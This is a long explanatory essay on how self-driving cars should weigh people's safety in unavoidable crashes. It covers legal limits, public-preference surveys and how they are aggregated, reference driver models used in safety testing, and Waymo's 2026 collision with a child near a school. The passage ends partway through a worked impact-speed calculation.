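Ethical valence theory lets designers choose the car's moral position. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed by it. The claim is stronger if the person would suffer a worse injury. Each person also has a "valence", a further weight that depends on their category, such as passenger or pedestrian. When the car can't satisfy every claim, it responds to them using a decision rule that its designers have chosen.

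A designer who gives pedestrians a high valence would choose path B in the earlier example because it is safest for the pedestrian. A designer who thinks a car owes special loyalty to its passengers could choose A. Evans and colleagues consider some loyalty reasonable, since passengers expect it, but they don't want only the passengers' interests to count.

The theory also doesn't add different people's claims together. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.04 and another gives each of five bus passengers a risk of 0.02. Minimising total risk favours the first path, since 0.04 is less than 0.10. If the car compares individuals instead, the cyclist has the strongest claim, so it should take the second path. Many people would accept that result for small risks but not if the five passengers were likely to die.

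*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later version of the theory, denies that the car makes moral decisions. Its example is a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet its users would rightly call the result discriminatory. On this view, machine ethics means limits that people impose on a machine's effects. This rightly places responsibility on people, but the method can accommodate almost any set of valences and doesn't tell them which to choose. In principle, the categories could include age, income or profession.

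### What Germany rules out

Germany has ruled out most of those options. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. They place human life above animals and property. For unavoidable accidents, they forbid "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", in the translation Evans and colleagues quote. They also forbid setting one victim off against another, but accept general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People who take part in creating a traffic risk may not sacrifice those who don't. The commission thought a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised in advance.

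Parliament put part of this into law in the act on autonomous driving of 2021. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, sets out its three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

1. It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does, it must not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

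The Munich planner meets the third requirement by leaving age, gender and similar features out of its severity scores. Evans and colleagues think the commission's rule still lets a car distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, because those categories describe what someone is doing on the road, not who they are.

A severity score that ignores age, as the ban requires, understates the risk to older people, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die in the same collision. But a car that could use age to protect the frail could also use it to favour people with more years to live, and a ban is easier to enforce than a promise to use age only for protection. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status anyway.

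He also points out that cars can treat people unequally without such weighting. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. Training data may include too few people from some groups, and developers may not notice the resulting errors unless they test each group separately. A car can therefore comply with the ban on weighing people and still hit more children than adults. Regulators would need to check detection rates as well as the cost function.

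The act's three requirements don't cover how to share a small risk that will probably hurt nobody. An expert group advising the European Commission addressed this in 2020, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. In its 20 recommendations, the group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and asked developers to apply "shared ethical principles", redress the unequal vulnerability of road users, and encourage a culture of responsibility.

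Geisslinger and colleagues gave their planner an equality term and a responsibility discount to follow these recommendations. In their simulations, vulnerable road users still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more. The recommendations don't specify how much a developer must reduce this difference in risk.

### Do trolley cases help?

The expert group's approach resembles the one that the transport researcher Noah Goodall had proposed in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). Goodall argued that automated driving constantly involves moral choices, mostly about small everyday risks, and that designers can handle these with risk management. A trolley case, by contrast, has two options with certain results.

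In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley problems against several objections, including the claim that such cases won't happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose who gets hurt could usually avoid the dilemma, while a faster car would lack the control to choose. Keeling mentions a plausible exception, adapted from Goodall's earlier work, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge.

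His main reply is that the cases can be useful even if they never happen. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still helps to predict how real gases behave. Similarly, a simplified case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill several pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. A car that only minimises harm must accelerate, but Keeling thinks it is morally permitted to brake, because killing people is morally different from failing to save them. The Munich planner would probably brake too, but for the wrong reason, since it calculates only collisions that involve the car and its scores would leave out the danger to the crowd.

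The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that reasoning about risk is a different kind of thinking from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard formula for decisions under uncertainty:

expected value = Σ (probability of an outcome × value of that outcome)

Real driving involves probabilities, but someone must still decide what makes one outcome better than another, and trolley cases can help with that. For example, if killing is worse than letting die, a severity score based only on injuries misses that difference.

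Keeling's reply rebuts the claim that the cases are irrelevant, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. Hölzer points out that they leave open how much moral weight a probability should have and how to compare injuries of different severity. A planner needs both answers to score even a single path. Paulo and Kirchmair, whose book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* he reviews, argue that realistic details would obscure the moral issue. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, but regulators have to write rules for realistic situations.

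Philosophers also disagree about the cases themselves. In 2008, Judith Jarvis Thomson abandoned her view that a bystander may turn the trolley, so a developer who had based a swerving policy on that view would have lost its best-known supporter.

The philosopher Rob Lawlor uses trolley cases to argue against swerving. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2022), he contends that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path if that would put others at risk, even if it would be right to turn the trolley. He reasons that people need places in traffic where they can count on being safe. His view is close to the Ford and Stanford engineers' duty-of-care answer, and it has the same difficulty when the risk to a bystander is trivial.

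United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, is a little more flexible. According to Hölzer, it allows a car to swerve only if three conditions hold:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
2. It won't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
3. It won't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

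Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in a crash. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other drivers may react unpredictably and the car may have failed to detect someone in its new path. A car that leaves the road may also lose grip or roll over. Braking is a good default for current cars, provided they may still swerve into a lane they detect is empty, as the regulation allows. This default doesn't determine how close to the cyclist the car should drive beforehand, which affects whether braking will be enough.

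## Choosing whose moral views to follow

The Munich planner took its weights from a small online survey. By then, more than two million people had used a website called Moral Machine to choose whom a self-driving car should save. Their answers are the largest record of what people say they want from such a car, but researchers disagree about what the answers mean. People also want different things from their own car than from other people's cars.

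### Forty million decisions

Researchers from MIT and several other universities launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Each visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person and pets. The visitor clicks the outcome they prefer.

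A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve include two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes nine factors and about 26 million possible scenes.

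*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, such as age, it measured how much more often players spared characters with one trait than characters with the opposite trait, averaged over everything else in the scenes. The difference for age was 0.49, so players spared the younger group about three times in four.

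Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course. Nearly half a million players also answered questions about themselves. Their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences.

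Countries differed more than these subgroups did. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used software to group those with similar answers:

| Cluster | Where | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
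| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, people of high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The project's website also scores each country from 0 to 1, where 0 is the weakest preference among the 117 ranked countries and 1 is the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists some of these scores. For saving more lives, Japan scores 0.00, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. Japan's zero means only that players in every other ranked country cared more about the number of lives saved, not that Japan's players ignored it.

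Some of these differences are correlated with characteristics of the players' societies. Players from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger number of people. Players from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. In poorer countries with weaker institutions, players were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing people break rules. A planner that discounts the risk to rule-breakers, as the Munich one does, would therefore fit public opinion better in some countries than in others.

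### Doubts about the answers

Moral Machine's players chose to take part, and their numbers ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another. Awad and colleagues accept that the players may not represent their countries. But they argue that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and that the results fit cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. They also think their players resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early, though this doesn't account for the views of pedestrians who will never ride in one. They advise policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

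The scenes are also unrealistic because the car knows for certain who is a child and who will die. Awad and colleagues left out uncertainty to keep the project manageable. Krügel and Uhl (2024) included it in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, which studied a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Participants moved a self-driving car sideways between two other road users, in 99 small steps, to choose its position. The chance of a collision was very small, but moving the car closer to one road user made hitting that one more likely. The middle position was the safest overall.

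On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger. This slightly increased the total chance of a collision but made a collision with the fuller vehicle less likely. Participants gave a cyclist only a little more room than a car with one occupant, perhaps because the instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved. On a real road, a cyclist is more vulnerable than someone in a car, so the experiment probably understates how much room people would want to leave cyclists.

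The forced choice caused bigger disagreements. A Moral Machine player can't say that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. Roughly half had to choose which group the car should kill, and their answers closely matched Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most people with that option also chose it for children and the elderly, and it was the most popular answer on every factor except the number of lives.

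In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and the elderly indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but a small majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

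Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. But the preference for people of high status disappeared, because players who had favoured them in the dilemmas mostly set that slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's forced choices in the dilemmas, which may have kept some answers close to those choices.

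Both methods therefore suggest that most people want the car to save more lives and don't want gender, fitness or status to count. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found much the same when people drove a virtual car. The drivers mostly spared the larger group, and other characteristics had limited influence. The methods still conflict on age. Germany has settled that question with a legal ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, including age. Awad and colleagues don't say that governments must follow public opinion here, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

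### Other people's cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Unlike Moral Machine, the surveys asked people which car they would buy. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

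The third survey asked participants to imagine that they were riding with a family member. They still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people had 100 points to divide among different types of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

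Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is better off if their own car makes an exception for them. Governments often solve such problems by making the rule compulsory, as they do with some vaccinations. Participants in the fifth survey mostly disliked compulsion, although they found it more acceptable to force a sacrifice on a self-driving car than on a human driver. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

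A compulsory rule could therefore increase road deaths. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year if everyone drives, 10 if everyone uses self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 9 if those cars minimise deaths instead. If 59% of people switch to the passenger-protecting cars and deaths fall in proportion, 47 people die each year. If a law requires the cars that minimise deaths and only 21% switch, 81 die. In this example, the law saves lives only if it deters fewer than one person in a hundred from switching.

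The survey answers are weak evidence for such a large drop, since a stated likelihood of buying is not a market share. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they measured opinion at the beginning of a new public issue and that it might not last. The survey also asked about buying a car, whereas a robotaxi passenger buys a ride and may never learn how the company has weighed their safety against a pedestrian's. The company still has a reason to favour its customers, but a rule binding it and all its competitors would remove much of that reason.

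Later studies support parts of the finding. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) surveyed 460 people in China and also found a large gap between the designs they preferred and the cars they would buy. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that willingness to sacrifice the passenger was highest among people who judged a scene from the pedestrian's perspective and lowest among those who judged it from the passenger's.

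Krügel and Uhl's results are more encouraging. Participants who imagined themselves inside the car still moved it away from the fuller vehicle about as much as other participants did, although this increased their own risk. A follow-up with 108 people confirmed that nearly all of them understood where they would be safest. People may refuse certain death for the sake of strangers but accept a tiny extra risk, and a planner's decisions will nearly always involve risks of that smaller kind.

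### One setting or a personal choice

Buyers or passengers could choose their car's ethical setting, or a single setting could be mandatory for all cars. A mandatory setting prevents people from making themselves safer by shifting risk onto others, and it lets other road users know what to expect. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan to choose among cars that would save the most people, save the occupants or save the pedestrians. Most British respondents wanted to buy a car that saved the most people or their own family members, while Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians.

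In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory setting than one that offered a choice. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that offering some choice may be the best policy, because getting people to switch to self-driving cars would probably save more lives than any particular setting. Their respondents had to assume that the cars cost no more than ordinary ones and prevented at least 90% of accidents. The setting matters less the more dangerous human drivers are compared with self-driving cars.

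The main objection to a personal moral setting is that pedestrians bear much of the risk and have no say in it. Reed and colleagues' goal function doesn't allow such a setting. Choosing a setting may also shift blame to the buyer. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether someone who knowingly picks one version of a moral algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes. If so, a parent who chose to protect a child in the back seat could face a claim from the family of a cyclist the car killed.

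A compromise would be to let passengers accept more risk to protect others, but not make themselves safer by exposing others to risk above a set limit. The Japanese respondents who wanted to save pedestrians could then do so. This might persuade fewer people to switch than a free choice would, because it excludes the setting that many buyers want most.

### Counting votes

Instead of choosing a setting, a government or company could let the public vote on individual dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine players. It has four steps:

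1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Software learns a set of weights for each person, such as how much age or the number of victims matters to them.
3. It averages these weights into a single set for the whole population.
4. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

The fourth step applies only when the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical model, most common voting rules would produce the same winner, so the designers' choice of rule hardly matters. The method gives an answer even when ethicists disagree, and averaging may cancel out individuals' odd mistakes.

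Averaging people's moral preferences doesn't cancel out a prejudice that many of them share. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a survey establishes facts about preferences, not about what is right. If a culture puts less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a car that follows that culture's average preferences will do the same.

Averaging also gives minority opinions less influence than their share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population with two groups. If 70% of people care only about how many people die and 30% care only about who was crossing legally, the average gives deaths a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When the groups disagree about an outcome, the minority wins only if the difference in legality is more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as large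 as the difference in deaths. If both kinds of difference are equally common and equally large, the minority wins about 26% of disputes, despite being 30% of the population. If the two groups' priorities are close to opposite, the minority's share of wins can fall to about one in eight.

The majority can take the rest by lying about its views. In this example, its members could claim to prefer saving people who cross illegally, just strongly enough to cancel the minority's weight. The minority can exaggerate too, but Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever both groups settle on strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

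Other ways of combining views have their own faults. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their weights gives the minority its fair 30% share on average and removes any reason to lie, but it lets one stranger's opinions decide life-and-death questions. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone would solve the problem and want people with conflicting values to debate them as well as vote.

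### The ethical decision head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) also proposes learning from people's comparisons, with a method companies commonly use to train chatbots. It describes a small neural network that would take over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision. The network would choose whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right.

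To train it, the researchers wrote 200 emergency scenes and showed people pairs of possible responses, asking which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score R that would predict these answers:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The decision network then practised on the scenes, earning reward mostly for responses that the second network scored highly. It chose the response that hit the fewest pedestrians, the right one by a simple utilitarian standard, in only 42.5% of test scenes. When the researchers removed the human comparisons and trained the network on a reward they had written themselves, it did so in 90.3%.

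Mbrice and colleagues report that the first version sacrificed the car's occupants in about half of the scenes, and they conclude that it had faithfully learned what people reward in practice. But the comparisons came from only two people, both recruited at a college. The researchers acknowledge this limit, yet the paper makes general statements about how humans live their ethics that go well beyond what such a small sample can support.

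At least part of the result looks like a training failure. The network never swerved left, although that was the correct response in half of the 200 scenes. A bias toward heroism or against redirecting harm might explain why it didn't swerve, but not why it would swerve right and never left. Always swerving left would have been correct about half the time, which is better than the network's 42.5%.

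More raters would make the scores more reliable, but they wouldn't protect minority views. Suppose 70% of raters prefer swerving in a particular scene and 30% prefer staying on course. The formula gives swerving a score about 0.85 higher, which accurately reflects the disagreement. But after training, the network always takes the response it scores highest, so it swerves every time and the preference of the 30% is never followed. Recording who gave each answer would at least let a regulator see which groups are repeatedly outvoted.

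### Shared principles and local law

Developers could look for principles that people accept despite holding different moral theories. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* treats public preferences as one input, to be screened for bias and tested against several ethical theories before they become policy. A preference for saving more lives would probably survive these checks, while one for saving executives would not. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scored 51,122 Moral Machine players against ethical theories. It left out gender, fitness and social status because those theories don't distinguish between people on such grounds.

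Some evidence suggests that ethicists agree about ordinary driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) had 457 professional ethicists rate everyday scenes, such as a parent who speeds up at a yellow light on the way to school. The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no significant difference to how much weight they gave the driver's character, the rules or the outcome. Cecchini and colleagues think this makes it feasible to base a car's decisions on shared judgements.

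Their other results make such judgements look less stable. Ethicists who watched the scenes on video rated drivers who obeyed the rule higher than those who broke it, by 4.9 to 3.3 on a ten-point scale. Ethicists who read the same scenes as text preferred the rule-breakers, by 5.2 to 3.8. A developer could therefore get opposite instructions from the same profession by changing the survey's format. The driver's character, as a caring or an abusive parent, mattered in both formats, but it is unclear how a programmer should use that finding, since a car has no such character.

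Broad principles also leave difficult cases unresolved. Nearly everyone may accept that a car should treat people equally, but that could mean exposing them to equal risk, counting them equally when adding up harm, or ignoring who they are. Someone still has to choose among these meanings when they conflict, as with the Munich planner's principles.

A company could instead follow the law of each place where it operates. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* takes up Himmelreich's complaint that trolley cases treat a political problem as a purely moral one. Cars in San Francisco and Guangzhou will drive under different laws, and people there need to agree politically on what those laws should require. Voters can replace the legislators who wrote a law, but not a company's engineers or the players of an online game. A law can also protect a minority from the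 majority's preferences, as Germany's ban does.

But the law gives little guidance on how to divide small risks, and legislators can share their voters' prejudices. Moral views, like driving customs, don't follow national borders neatly. In practice, the law works best as an outer limit. It can forbid some grounds for choosing between people and cap the risk a car may impose on others. Developers can then use public surveys to set the remaining weights and publish their choices.

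### The same answer every time

Pedestrians in a city now share the road with thousands of drivers who hold different moral views, few of whom have thought about what they would do in an emergency. If a fleet follows one rule, anyone the rule disadvantages faces that disadvantage near every car in the fleet. For example, some drivers might swerve towards an elderly person to save a child and others might not, but every car in a fleet with a strong preference for saving younger people would swerve.

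Drivers can also respond to something nobody anticipated, while a formula uses only the features its designers included. People change their minds too, and Awad and colleagues expect that preferences may shift once self-driving cars have killed real people. A company can update its software overnight, but it has little reason to reopen a moral question that isn't causing it trouble. A law could require a review every few years and after any death in which the car had to choose between people.

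If all cars follow the same moral rules, every pedestrian gets the same treatment whoever is riding in the car, and a regulator can test that treatment before anyone is hurt. Testing is easier with a published list of weights than with a network trained on comparisons, whose priorities researchers have to infer from its choices. A written rule also lets people reject their own biases. Moral Machine players favoured people of high status when choosing between victims, but most rejected that preference when they saw it on a slider. A human driver who swerves away from a well-dressed pedestrian and towards a homeless one may never know why, and no one else is likely to find out.

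## Testing the car against a model of a careful driver

A regulator needs to know how a car responds to a sudden danger ahead, whatever rules and weights its developer has chosen. The car has little driving record before release, so regulators and companies use simulation to compare it with a reference driver model, which stands in for a human. They put both through the same dangerous event and require the car to do at least as well as the model.

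### How a replay becomes a pass mark

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual procedure. For a vehicle that cuts in on a motorway, it has four steps:

1. Researchers use recorded traffic to find plausible ranges for the speeds, the gap and the sideways movement.
2. Software picks combinations from those ranges and builds a simulated event from each one.
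3. The reference driver model drives through every event. If it avoids a collision, the event counts as preventable.
4. The automated driving system drives through the same events and should avoid a collision in every preventable one.

Testers can also replay a single real crash, with the car in one run and the modelled human in the other.

The method avoids the billions of miles of driving that statistical proof would require, but its pass mark depends on how good the modelled driver is. Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving skilfully in an emergency. If the modelled driver notices risk too late, a dangerous car can pass the test. If the modelled driver is too cautious, developers are pushed towards cars that brake unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues recommend building the model from skilled drivers' behaviour in emergencies, since ordinary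 driving doesn't show what people are capable of.

### Two careful drivers in one regulation

United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. They cover three events: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. The regulation offers the models as guidance on which collisions such a driver could prevent. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

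The model that the regulation calls "Performance model 1" reacts after a fixed delay. According to Wang and colleagues, it comes from Japan, where researchers had trained drivers make emergency stops to determine its parameters. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how it handles a cut-in:

1. The other vehicle can wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without any response.
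2. Once it goes further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to be ready to brake.
3. The model then brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

If the car is closing on the other vehicle at 10 m/s, the model therefore waits until the gap is below 20 metres. It then needs about 9.5 metres of that gap to match speeds, so its brakes are strong enough. The model's weakness is its fixed delay before braking. If a vehicle 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model is ready to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over.

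"Performance model 2", the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles are heading and grades the danger with two scores from 0 to 1. One rises when the car is no longer driving defensively, and the other rises when a crash is imminent. While the crash score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the defensive-driving score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². Once the crash score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². This model brakes less hard than the fixed-delay model but can start much earlier.

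### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested whether either model behaves like a competent and careful driver when a crash is close. They used SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. Its database held 685 suitable cut-ins, three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out distracted drivers and those who steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video was too poor, which left 38.

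They reconstructed how both vehicles had moved in each event, then removed the human driver's braking, so that the car kept a constant speed until a model braked. The other vehicle always repeated its original path. When the car never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision. The human drivers had avoided a collision in all 38.

| Compared with the human driver | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
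|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In all three crashes, the other vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast. People respond sooner when a situation is more urgent, but the fixed-delay model uses the same 1.15-second delay however fast the other vehicle is moving sideways.

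The fuzzy model, by contrast, can react too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver did, and in one it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier test on everyday motorway traffic, in which the model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

The SHRP2 drivers were not chosen for their competence, however. In the preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report that 66% of the drivers in their sample were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. They suspect that the sample drove about as safely as the average person, or less so. If so, the result is worse for the fixed-delay model, because a careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did. The fuzzy model is also harder to judge, because its earlier braking may partly reflect the foresight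 of a careful driver. Its braking for a vehicle two lanes away is harder to justify as careful driving.

SHRP2's software flagged near-crashes mainly when a driver braked or swerved hard. A driver who saw a cut-in coming and eased off early would rarely have triggered it, so the database contains few of the drivers a careful-driver model should imitate.

Thirty-eight events of one kind can't show how the models perform in general, but three crashes are enough to show a problem with a model meant to represent a careful driver. A car approved against that model could crash where ordinary people would not. The fuzzy model could instead unfairly class a collision as preventable when no human could have prevented it. Olleja and colleagues want any model to pass tests on both crashes and near-crashes before it is used in a regulation.

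### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo built its own model of a reference driver, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) announced two papers on the method. Slides by Trent Victor, a Waymo safety researcher, show that the company fitted the model's response times to those of unimpaired people who had their eyes on the road.

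The model is based on surprise. A driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways, and responds once someone breaks those expectations clearly enough to change the driver's mind. The delay therefore varies with the situation, unlike in the fixed-delay model. Olleja and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks consider this approach.

Waymo tested NIEON on simulated versions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The Robot Report gives the results alongside those of Waymo's own driving software:

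| Simulated driver | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

On these figures, the software left less than half as much injury risk as the model of an attentive human (7% against 16%). The benchmark is demanding in one respect, since no real person always looks in the right place. But Waymo designed the model, wrote the software and ran the comparison, and a simulation can't show whether the car's sensors would have detected each danger on a real street.

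### A child between two cars

Waymo used its model to defend its car's driving in a real collision on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left and drove north at 17 mph, on a clear, dry day. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front.

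The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she was almost out of its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of the car's safety benefit.

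Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts only once the child is visible, so NIEON doesn't cover whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. In his view, a child appearing from between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event that a careful and competent driver prepares for. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he said such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but a much worse safety record.

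The car was within the 25 mph limit where it hit the girl, although a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out to KQED that Waymos keep to the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt her much more. His comparison with how people commonly drive is fair, but Koopman is asking how the car compares with a careful driver.

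The federal investigations are also about caution. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the regulator's inquiry on 28 January to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. NHTSA mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is determining the probable cause and plans to issue safety recommendations.

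Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. In June, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reported that both were still investigating the crash. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's January inquiry but reported no outcome.

### The dispute in numbers

A simple calculation shows how Waymo and Koopman can both have a point. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash, because Waymo's post doesn't say how far away the girl was when she appeared or how quickly the modelled human responded. If a car travels at speed v when a child appears at distance d, waits for a delay t and then brakes at b, it reaches the child at:

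impact speed = √(v² − 2b(d − vt))

If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car reaches the child before it starts to brake.

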